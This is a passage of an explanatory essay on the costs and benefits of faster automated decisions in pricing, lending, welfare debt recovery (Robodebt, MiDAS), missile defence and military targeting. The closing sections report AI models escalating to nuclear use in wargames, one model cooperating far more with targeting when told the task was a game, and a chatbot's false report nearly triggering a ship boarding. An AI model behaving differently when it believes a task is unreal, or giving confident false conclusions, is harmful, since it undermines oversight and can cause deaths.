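A speed advantage works differently among online shops, which also use software to watch rivals and change prices. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay consider sellers that can reprice at different speeds in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023). A shop that changes its prices once a week knows that a faster rival will respond to any cut within hours. The cut would win few customers, so the slower shop has less reason to make it.

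Suppose two shops sell similar products, with costs of zero for simplicity. Each shop's daily sales are

100 − 20 × its own price + 15 × its rival's price

If both shops set prices at the same time, each charges $4.00, sells 80 items and earns $320. If one shop becomes fast, its best price is $2.50 plus 0.375 times the slow shop's price. The slow shop takes this into account when it chooses its own price.

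| | Price | Items sold a day | Daily earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shops equally fast | 4.00 dollars | 80 each | 320 dollars each |
| Slow shop | 4.78 dollars | 69 | 329 dollars |
| Fast shop | 4.29 dollars | 86 | 369 dollars |

The fast shop undercuts its rival and gains the most, but customers pay more than before at both shops. The shops have made no agreement, and neither program has learned to collude. The sizes of these increases come from invented numbers, but prices rise whenever each shop's best response to a rival's higher price is to raise its own.

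The slow shop has no reason to catch up, because if it bought the same software, both shops' prices would return to 4.00 dollars and its earnings would fall from 329 dollars to 320. A slow trading firm, by contrast, wins almost no races until it matches the leaders. Trading firms therefore get into an arms race in speed, while shops can go on pricing at different speeds.

Brown and MacKay also collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers. Some changed prices within a day and others only weekly, and the slower ones charged more for the same products. The model predicts this pattern, but slower retailers may also charge more because their customers are more loyal or shop around less.

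### Private gain and public benefit

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can be worth a great deal to the person who gets it first and nothing to society. Someone who learns tomorrow's wheat price today can make a fortune trading on it, even if no more wheat is grown as a result. The same is true of speed in trading, because the traders' messages would arrive in the same order if every firm slowed down equally.

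Prices guide useful decisions, such as whether a company can afford to build a factory, but nobody makes those decisions in microseconds. Budish notes that a company publishes its quarterly earnings about once every 8 billion milliseconds, while the market is closed. Getting that news into the price within a day instead of a month could help investors put money into better companies, but getting it there 3 milliseconds sooner would probably benefit only the traders racing to act on it.

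Investors pay the estimated 5 billion dollars a year, but only part of it may be waste. Spending on microwave towers and specialised chips uses engineers and materials that could have done something else, while any profit the winning firms keep is a transfer from investors. In the simple model, firms spend all their winnings on competing for speed, but six firms that dominate a market probably keep some as profit. Much of what online shoppers lose to higher prices likewise goes to the sellers, although those prices also put some customers off buying.

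A trading firm that considered the competition for speed wasteful could not end it by dropping out. Its rivals would win the races it used to win, and investors would pay the same spread. Exchanges could change the rules, but many of them sell fast data feeds and space next to their computers, and these products would be worth less if being first no longer mattered.

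## Do faster decisions help people who apply for loans, benefits and permits?

Someone waiting for a disability benefit loses something every day, however long everyone else waits, whereas a trading firm gains from speed only by beating a rival. Most of the 853,000 Americans waiting for a first decision can earn very little without undermining their claim that they are unable to work.

A slow decision can reduce applicants' earnings long after the wait ends. In *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (2015), David Autor, Nicole Maestas and colleagues compared similar people who waited for different lengths of time because the Social Security Administration had assigned their claims, more or less at random, to faster or slower examiners. An extra 2.1 months of waiting reduced applicants' annual earnings in later years by about 5%, probably because it is harder to return to work after a longer absence.

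### Faster mortgages without more defaults

Some lenders have shortened the wait without making more bad loans. In *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2018) studied nearly all US mortgages from 2010 to 2016 and compared lenders that let customers complete the whole application online with other lenders. The online lenders took about 10 fewer days from application to closing, a reduction equal to 20% of the average time. They were 9.2 days faster on house purchases and 14.6 days faster on refinancing, where an owner replaces an existing mortgage.

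Online mortgage lenders use software that collects bank statements and tax returns directly, compares them with employment and property records, and flags missing documents. People still help decide whether to lend, but they spend less time gathering documents. Rocket Mortgage, for example, could approve an application in as little as eight minutes. Yet a typical online mortgage still appears to have taken about 40 days, because approval is only one step in buying a house.

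Fuster and colleagues measured errors by defaults on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which mainly serves lower-income borrowers. After they adjusted for loan characteristics, default rates were about 25% lower at the online lenders. Interest rates were about the same. Borrowers chose their own lender, so more careful people may have preferred to apply online. But if the faster process had made lenders careless, defaults should have been higher.

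The online lenders also slowed down less in busy periods. When applications doubled, processing took 13.5 days longer at traditional lenders and 7.5 days longer at online ones. The online lenders' refusal rates fell relative to those of other lenders, so they did not keep up by turning more people away.

### A machine competing with loan officers

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a large American car-loan company that randomly assigned about 2 million applications to either an automated system or its staff, resulting in 140,000 loans. The automated system's loans were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default than the staff's (a 6.8% reduction) and 10.2% more profitable. Part of the extra profit came from charging borrowers interest rates that were 0.44 percentage points higher.

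Random assignment made the two sets of applications alike, but the loans could still differ. Car dealers usually collect offers from several lenders, so staff who offered lower rates may have attracted different customers.

The company had stricter rules for loans above 125% of the car's value. Staff tended to approve risky borrowers just below that limit, probably because they could offer them a better rate and win the business. Among loans just below the limit, the machine's loans were 8 percentage points less likely to have defaulted after three years. This advantage seems to have come from applying the company's standards more consistently. The experiment did not measure how long decisions took.

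That advantage can disappear when the economy changes. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied car loans from the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen, which automated more of their approvals for applicants above certain credit scores. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, automated and manual loans near those cut-offs defaulted at similar rates. Afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years.

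Khoei argues that staff realised government relief had temporarily inflated credit scores. Staff approved smaller loans with shorter terms, while nobody could update the automated systems without new repayment data. The gap narrowed over the next three years.

The direction of the 14.3-point estimate is more believable than its size, which is hard to accept when only 2.7% of all the loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a cut-off raised the chance of automated approval by only about 8 points, so Khoei had to multiply a small difference in defaults by more than ten to estimate the effect of automation. This also multiplied any error in that difference.

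### What people do with quick money

Quick loans may attract different borrowers. *Fintech Borrowers* (Di Maggio and Yao, 2020) compared people who took personal loans from online lenders with similar people in the same area who borrowed from traditional ones. The online borrowers were 1.1 percentage points more likely to default, a large difference when the average default rate was 1.4%. They were also more likely to buy a car in the first few months, and their total debts grew faster.

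Di Maggio and Yao suggest that quick and easy credit appeals to people who use it to keep up their spending, but they could not separate the effect of speed from other differences, such as online lenders' heavier reliance on credit reports. Speed may also affect how carefully people choose a loan. ideas42 (2025), a non-profit that applies behavioural science, interviewed people who had taken loans decided in as little as 60 seconds and concluded that the way a quick application presents the options can lead borrowers to choose unsuitable ones.

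The best evidence on speed itself comes from a Mexican online lender. In *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023) studied 11,512 of its loans, worth about 75 to 150 dollars each and due within 30 days. The lender gave preliminary approval during a single online session, but an employee sent the payments to the bank in batches two to four times a day. Customers who applied just too late for one batch waited 9.8 hours longer on average than those who had just made it, or about twice as long. Customers didn't know about the batches, so the two groups should have been otherwise alike.

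The extra wait raised the share of loans repaid by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 10.3. This is a 21% reduction in defaults relative to the overall default rate of 26.7%. Burlando and colleagues had to infer the cut-off times from when payments went out, and they dropped loans submitted in the 20 minutes after each cut-off to avoid misclassifying them. Changing the length of that 20-minute period made little difference.

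A simple comparison across all the loans gives the opposite result, with slightly lower repayment for each additional hour of waiting. This is probably because applications with problems took longer and came from riskier borrowers.

Customers whose loans were delayed were no more likely to withdraw, so the delay did not work by putting people off. The improvement was concentrated among married borrowers whose money arrived the next day instead of the same day. A night's wait may have given them time to reconsider a purchase or discuss it with their spouse. But Burlando and colleagues could not see how borrowers spent the money. A chance to gamble may have passed before the money arrived, or borrowers may have repaid this loan by taking another elsewhere, which would leave them no better off.

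The lender almost certainly gained. If defaulters repay nothing, a lender has to charge about $36 on every $100 it lends to get its money back at a 73.3% repayment rate, and about $27 at 78.9%.

Approval was as fast as before, and only the money arrived later. A lender could therefore keep making instant decisions but hold payments overnight. That would still hurt someone who needs medicine that evening, and Burlando and colleagues do not claim that borrowers were better off overall. The Mexican customers also did not expect the delay. If a lender announced it in advance, impatient borrowers might go to a faster competitor.

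### Australia's Robodebt

Governments have also used fast systems to take money back. From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments dating back to 2010–11. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, it relied heavily on a process called income averaging. This was a fixed calculation on matched records and involved no learned model:

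1. The software took a person's income from tax office records, often as a total for the whole year.
2. It spread that income evenly over the fortnights in the period.
3. It compared the result with what the person had told the welfare agency they earned each fortnight.
4. If the figures differed, the agency asked the person to explain. If they did not answer, or had no proof, it could calculate a debt from the averages.

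Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims a benefit of 550 dollars a fortnight for the other half. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100, they are entitled to the full amount because they earned nothing while claiming. But averaging their income over the year gives 1,000 dollars for every fortnight. The software would calculate that they had been overpaid by 450 dollars a fortnight and owed 5,850 dollars for the half-year. This error did not affect people with steady jobs, but few people on unemployment benefit have had a steady job all year.

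Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt left that work to recipients, who had to find payslips that were sometimes more than five years old. Some could not respond to the letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Making recipients investigate let the agency work much faster. Press reports at the time said it went from about 20,000 inquiries a year to about 20,000 a week.

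*Accountability and justice*, a submission calling for a public inquiry, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of about 4,000 dollars each. The agency pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost 752 million dollars. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

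Nobody knows how many of these people had been overpaid, because a yearly average doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In 2020 the government cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, so all of those debts were wrong in law, though some recipients may still have owed something.

The Robodebt scheme faced heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averages as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Tribunals had repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions about the scheme's legality, The New Daily (2023) reported. It found that the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides, according to Reuters (2025).

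Compensation took even longer. The Federal Court approved a further 475 million dollars on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Reuters puts the government's total repayment and compensation costs at 2.4 billion dollars. The payments The Conversation lists add up to only about 1.3 billion, so the Reuters figure probably includes cancelled debts.

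### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013 to find fraud. MiDAS also used fixed rules and simple matching. According to a US federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the software could spread a worker's pay for a quarter over all the weeks in it, then treat any week in which the worker had reported no earnings as a sign of fraud.

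The software sent the worker an online questionnaire. If the worker did not answer within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud, and no employee had to approve the finding. Many people never saw the questions because they had stopped checking their accounts once they no longer claimed benefits. The agency could demand the benefits back plus a penalty of four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

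The agency stopped making findings without human review in 2015. In 2017, it reviewed its old cases and found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong. Employees had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong. Employees seem to have prevented some errors, though they may have handled different kinds of cases, and they were still a very poor check. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, nine years after MiDAS started.

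Speed made these disasters worse, even if bad rules caused them. A clerk who averaged incomes by hand would have calculated the same false debts, but at 20,000 inquiries a year, the Australian agency would have needed more than 20 years to reach 433,000 people. Staff who had to ask employers for pay records would also have kept finding that the averages were wrong.

### Approving quickly and refusing quickly

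A wrongly approved applicant has the money while the agency checks the claim, but a wrongly refused one goes without it until an appeal succeeds. Wrong approvals are also easier to find, because the agency can check a sample of approved claims at any time. It often learns of a wrong refusal only if the applicant complains. Lenders also have trouble finding wrong refusals, because they see which borrowers default but never learn which refused applicants would have repaid.

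Suppose a benefit office takes 60 days to decide a claim, and each day of waiting costs an eligible applicant 10 dollars. Software that approves claims in a day saves each eligible applicant 590 dollars. Each wrong approval costs the office 5,000 dollars, half of which it later recovers. Even if staff would have caught every wrong approval, the software is worth using as long as fewer than 19% of its approvals are wrong.

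Now suppose the software also refuses claims, saving the office 100 dollars of staff time on each refusal. Someone wrongly refused has to appeal. If the appeal takes 266 days, the average for a US disability hearing, they get their money 207 days later than if staff had approved the claim, at a cost of 2,070 dollars. Automatic refusal is then worthwhile only if fewer than about 5% of refusals are wrong. If half of the people wrongly refused never appeal and each lose a benefit worth 5,000 dollars, the limit falls to about 3%.

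Quick refusals have some value too. Someone who learns within a minute that a bank will not lend to them can try another bank the same day. A quick refusal helps much less when the government is the only place to apply.

Fast approval is harder to justify when the office cannot get its money back. In the example, if the office recovers nothing, the highest acceptable error rate falls from 19% to just under 11%. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that fraudsters took 100 to 135 billion dollars in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11 to 15% of the total paid. By this measure the states paid too quickly, unless waiting cost applicants more than 10 dollars a day. At 20 dollars a day, which is plausible for someone who has just lost all their income, the highest acceptable error rate returns to 19%.

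Checking applications after the money is paid protects public funds only if someone does the checking. John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan studied the US government's pandemic loans to small businesses in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (2023). Borrowers did not have to repay these loans if they met certain conditions. Signs of misreporting, such as businesses that did not appear in official registers, were concentrated in loans made by certain online lenders. The government forgave suspicious loans about as often as other loans.

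A later check can also harm the people who were approved. Under Robodebt, which checked past payments, many recipients received demands for money they had spent years earlier. Approving people quickly and checking afterwards is safe for them only if the agency has to prove that a payment was wrong. Checking soon also helps, because the agency can stop a monthly benefit after one or two payments, though a large payment may be gone before anyone checks.

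For building permits, a wrong approval can be worse than a wrong refusal. In April 2025, California's governor announced that Los Angeles would use AI software from Archistar to check plans for rebuilding homes destroyed by wildfires. Its backers said it could cut the wait from weeks or months to hours or days. If the software wrongly flags a plan, the owner loses time correcting it or arguing with the building department, but if it misses a dangerous design and nobody else notices, people may move into an unsafe house.

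In January 2026, US Medicare began a six-state test of WISeR, a system in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments. A clinician must make any decision to refuse, so the test treats a wrongful refusal as a more dangerous mistake than a wrongful approval. But the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when it does not pay for a treatment, which gives them a reason to refuse too often.

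### Do people want a faster decision?

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch surveyed about 4,000 Americans on whether they would prefer a person or an algorithm to make a decision about them. Each respondent imagined one of four situations: winning a coffee-shop gift card, applying for a bank loan, seeking a place in a medical trial or facing a traffic fine. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent a person or an algorithm, described the cost, speed and accuracy of each, and let the respondent switch.

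*When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, a Brookings summary by the same researchers, reports that 57% of respondents chose the algorithm when it was faster, compared with 48% when the person was equally fast. Price mattered more, with 61% choosing the algorithm when it offered a better deal and 43% when the terms were equal. When one option made many errors and the other few, 74% chose the more accurate one. When respondents were told nothing about accuracy, 65% preferred a person.

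People who imagined applying for a loan chose the algorithm more often (58%) than those who imagined facing a fine (44%). Bambauer and Risch attribute this to the higher stakes of the fine, but a car loan usually involves more money than a traffic ticket. Respondents may instead have been more willing to let a machine give them something than take something away. The survey did not test that explanation directly, and people who are actually waiting for money might value speed more than people who only imagine it.

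A quick answer can also seem disrespectful. In *Reverence over Rapidness*, a summary of twelve experiments with 6,971 participants, Yang reports that people thought more highly of an AI system when it took longer over moral trade-offs than over similar choices with no moral element. The trade-offs included dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and decisions about how to divide resources. People preferred this even when the slower decision led to a worse result.

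Yang's explanation is that people expect a good decision-maker to hesitate over a moral choice, and they expect the same of machines, whether or not the extra time improves the decision. A benefits office could therefore make its software seem more thoughtful by adding a pause that has no effect on the decision. This would be harmless if the pause lasted a few seconds, but applicants would lose money if they had to wait a few more weeks.

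## What has faster decision-making achieved in war?

An army cannot undo a mistaken missile strike the way a benefits office can repay someone it wrongly refused. But armies also have better reasons to hurry than most organisations. An incoming missile leaves its target only seconds or minutes to respond, and each side in a battle gains by acting before the other.

### Boyd's loop

The best-known argument for speed in war comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist in the 1970s. He described fighting as a loop of four steps, often called the OODA loop after their initials:

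1. Observe: gather information about the situation.
2. Orient: work out what it means, using experience, training and knowledge of the enemy.
3. Decide what to do.
4. Act, which changes the situation, so the loop starts again.

Suppose one commander completes the loop in two minutes and the other in five. By the time the slower commander acts, the faster one has acted twice, so the slower one's action suits a situation that no longer exists. Making sense of the surprise then slows that commander further. Boyd thought a small lead could grow in this way until the slower side could no longer respond coherently. Trading firms have no such cumulative advantage, because losing one race does not make a firm slower in the next.

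Boyd's favourite example was the Korean War, in which American F-86 fighters beat Soviet-built MiG-15s that could climb faster. He attributed this to the F-86's wide view and powered controls, which let pilots see more and switch manoeuvres sooner. American pilots were also better trained on average, so the example does not isolate the effect of speed.

Boyd gave most weight to orientation. A pilot who mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy gains nothing by completing the loop quickly. People who summarise his theory often leave out the emphasis on orientation and keep only the claim that the quicker side wins.

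The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, made that claim central to the AI strategy it adopted in January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He concluded that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI systems that do not behave quite as intended.

Most of Hegseth's orders concern how quickly the armed forces adopt software. The forces must be able to use the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. This differs from Boyd's kind of speed, since an army could update its software every month and still take a day to approve a strike. But the strategy also includes AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks.

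In the terms of the delay-error rule, Hegseth asserted that delay does more harm than error, but he gave no estimate of either risk. His claim is much more plausible for missile defence than for choosing what to bomb.

### Stopping missiles

Navies automated their ships' defences against missiles decades ago, mostly with fixed rules, because missiles can arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot. A ship's radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon. If the antenna is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres, the radar can first detect it about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in just over 90 seconds. An officer who needed 20 seconds to approve each shot could approve only four in that time, so if ten missiles came at once, most would get through. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track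 and fire at a missile without waiting for a person.

Faster warnings can also save lives. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the Air Force's special operations command, as saying that AI cut the time needed to send threat information to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds during the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran. An aircraft flying at 500 km/h covers about 167 kilometres in 20 minutes, but only about 400 metres in three seconds. Conley is describing his own side's success, but it is easy to see how pilots would benefit.

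A quick response depends on detecting the threat. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six soldiers. Army investigators found that American and allied forces had intercepted most of Iran's attacks but had not detected this drone (CBS News, *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*). Faster decisions after detection would therefore not have saved the soldiers. The only air-defence system nearby was also poorly equipped to shoot down drones. It was a Patriot battery more than 10 miles away, and soldiers said the Army had turned down requests for anti-drone equipment (Associated Press, *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*).

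### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by features such as speed and flight path, and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. It can wait for an operator's approval or fire automatically unless the operator stops it.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both airmen died. British military investigators found that the system had classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and that the jet's device for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the target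 had been a real missile.

Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the commander ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. Nobody ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

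In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. Patriots had fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and had almost certainly stopped them all. But friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the war. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on just one mission in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its missile alarms would be false. When real threats are rare enough, a system can be right about almost every object it tracks and still be dangerously unreliable when it reports a threat.

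The board recommended giving operators more control, but operators also make fatal mistakes under time pressure. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Later investigations blamed an overwhelmed crew (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The Navy's investigators found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

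Automatic fire makes the most sense where missiles are likely and friendly aircraft are few. A warship under missile attack far out at sea fits that description much better than a battery beside a busy air base.

### Choosing targets

Most targets on a bombing list are fixed, so commanders usually have more time to choose them than to stop a missile. The US military now does much of this work with the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines more than 150 data sources, and staff use it to view and coordinate operations. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained models to find people and vehicles in drone video and satellite images. According to The Washington Institute, Anthropic's language model Claude has added a further layer of reasoning to Maven.

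People still approve the strikes. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders have traditionally all played a part before a crew launches a weapon, as Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes. These are AI-assisted decisions, in which the software affects which targets people see and how long they have to consider each one. (In Gaza, some Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking a target that software had recommended.)

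Maven made an early part of this process much faster. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how well they fitted an operation's aims. The Los Angeles Times, citing people involved in a Pentagon investigation, reported that before the attack on Iran, staff did much of that work in several minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

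The attack began on 28 February 2026. American forces reportedly hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 2,000 in four days. They had hit 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor, or within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute. If it took 38 days, they averaged about 320 targets a day after the first day, less than a third of the first day's total.

By contrast, the American-led coalition against Islamic State carried out nearly 2,000 air strikes between August 2014 and January 2015, according to John Kerry, then US secretary of state. The two counts are not quite comparable, because a single strike can hit several targets. Much of the difference probably had nothing to do with AI. The coalition was often looking for small groups of fighters moving among civilians, while American planners had had years to list Iranian bases. Large opening bombardments also predate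 Maven. On the first day of the main air campaign against Iraq in March 2003, American and allied forces launched about 1,700 sorties, roughly 500 of them cruise missile strikes.

AI therefore shortened some of the preparation, but nobody has published an estimate of how many fewer targets the same forces would have hit without it. The number of aircraft, missiles and crews also limits the pace of a campaign.

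### The school in Minab

On that first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The reported death toll varies:

- UN and Iranian officials put it at 168 or more in March, including over 100 children under 12, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*.
- Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 in April, including 120 pupils, as DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, reports.
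- The Los Angeles Times puts it at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show a wall separating it from the base by 2016 or 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Seven years later, that database still listed the school as a military site. Central Command, which ran the campaign, set the missile's coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays a New York Times account of the preliminary findings.

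Investigators had nearly finished the full Pentagon report months earlier, but officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon still had not released its findings by 26 November. What the public knows about them comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. A UN fact-finding mission has publicly concluded that there are reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*).

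The officials blamed several failures. The White House demanded an overwhelming first blow, which left less time to check targets. Some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Hegseth had cut the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. If each review took an hour, one person would have needed 1,000 hours to check the first day's targets. Nobody from that team reviewed the school, and it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

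AI's part in the strike is disputed. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. Maven did not create the wrong entry, which had gone uncorrected through years of much slower work. Outdated records have also misled planners who were not using AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because military databases still listed it at its old address.

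But haste may have removed the last chance to find the error. Because the school building could not move, delaying the strike by a day would have risked much less than delaying an attack on a missile launcher about to fire, although people or equipment might have left if the site had been a real base. Commanders seem to have used the hours that Maven saved mainly to prepare more targets. They could have used some of that time to check fixed targets again, just as the optimal rule in Wald's test is to gather more evidence when evidence becomes easier to gather.

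Palantir has since built a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with it told journalists that it had already caught some. General-purpose models may not be ready for that job. Vals AI, a research company, asked current models to mark military targets on satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025. One image showed children in a playground. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of ordinary tests, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. Results varied widely between companies' models, and the test did not involve Maven.

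### Did AI targeting reduce civilian deaths in Somalia?

Better-informed attacks could in principle spare civilians, as supporters of military AI often argue. Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths, looked for such an effect in Somalia, where the US military introduced Project Maven's image-recognition models in December 2017. Its analysis, presented in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The figures below come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the version published in The Intercept, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

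| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

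The comparison cannot show that Maven caused either increase. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes with and without it. Maven might have helped officers find more targets, or they might have ordered more strikes anyway because the rules had changed. The data do not support the claim that Maven reduced harm, but the looser rules could have hidden a modest improvement.

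Individual cases show how AI can contribute to a mistake, but not how often it does. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor, Barakat, said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was right, Maven sped up the step Boyd called observation, but the failure came in the next step, orientation, when nobody correctly worked out who was in the vehicle.

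### Crises between states

In a crisis between states, leaders also need time to send signals, interpret the other side's and reconsider. When American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, most of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike. After nearly a week of discussion he chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down. The Americans learned decades later that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons.

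Some of the delays during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 were dangerous. An important letter from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy, and the two governments set up a direct communications link the following year. Leaders benefited from getting messages sooner but also from taking longer to commit to an attack.

Automated responses can take away the time people need to check whether an attack is real. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of mistaking a harmless move for an attack in each encounter. If it responds automatically, the chance of at least one mistaken counterattack in 100 encounters is 63%. If people have an hour to check and catch nine out of ten mistakes, the chance falls to under 10%. A mistaken counterattack is still a real attack, so the other side's system may correctly respond to it. Trading programs have set each other off in a similar way during sudden market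 crashes.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame of such a crisis, run by RAND, an American policy institute. The game involved the United States, China, Japan and the Koreas, with humans commanding forces that included many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also switched systems to more autonomous settings to show their resolve, since a threat is more credible if nobody can call it off. This discourages deliberate attacks but also makes an accidental one harder to stop. One game cannot show how likely unintended escalation is, but it shows how sensible choices on each side could lead to it.

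More recent wargames have put language models in charge. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play eight countries over 14 turns. All five models tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and on rare occasions some used nuclear weapons. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between newer models. At least one side used short-range nuclear weapons in 95% of the crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated much further when it faced a deadline.

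Payne's deadline result is the most relevant to speed, though it came from few games and the deadline was a number of turns rather than minutes. The models may also have been more willing to use nuclear weapons because they treated the crises as games. In Vals AI's tests, which also asked models to pick targets in simulated drone footage, GPT-6 Astra's willingness to cooperate rose from 6% to 92% when researchers told it the task was part of a computer game. Governments are also unlikely to give a chatbot direct control of nuclear weapons. A more likely danger is that a model gives leaders false information and they act on it too quickly.

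In 2026, a chatbot's mistake nearly led the U.S. military to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. An American analyst asked the chatbot about the ship, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst passed this on in an official-looking report. Military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation, according to four sources interviewed by CNN (The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*). A cargo ship moves slowly enough to give officials time to check a report. An enemy could also cause such an error deliberately by corrupting the data that a rival's systems use (Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*).

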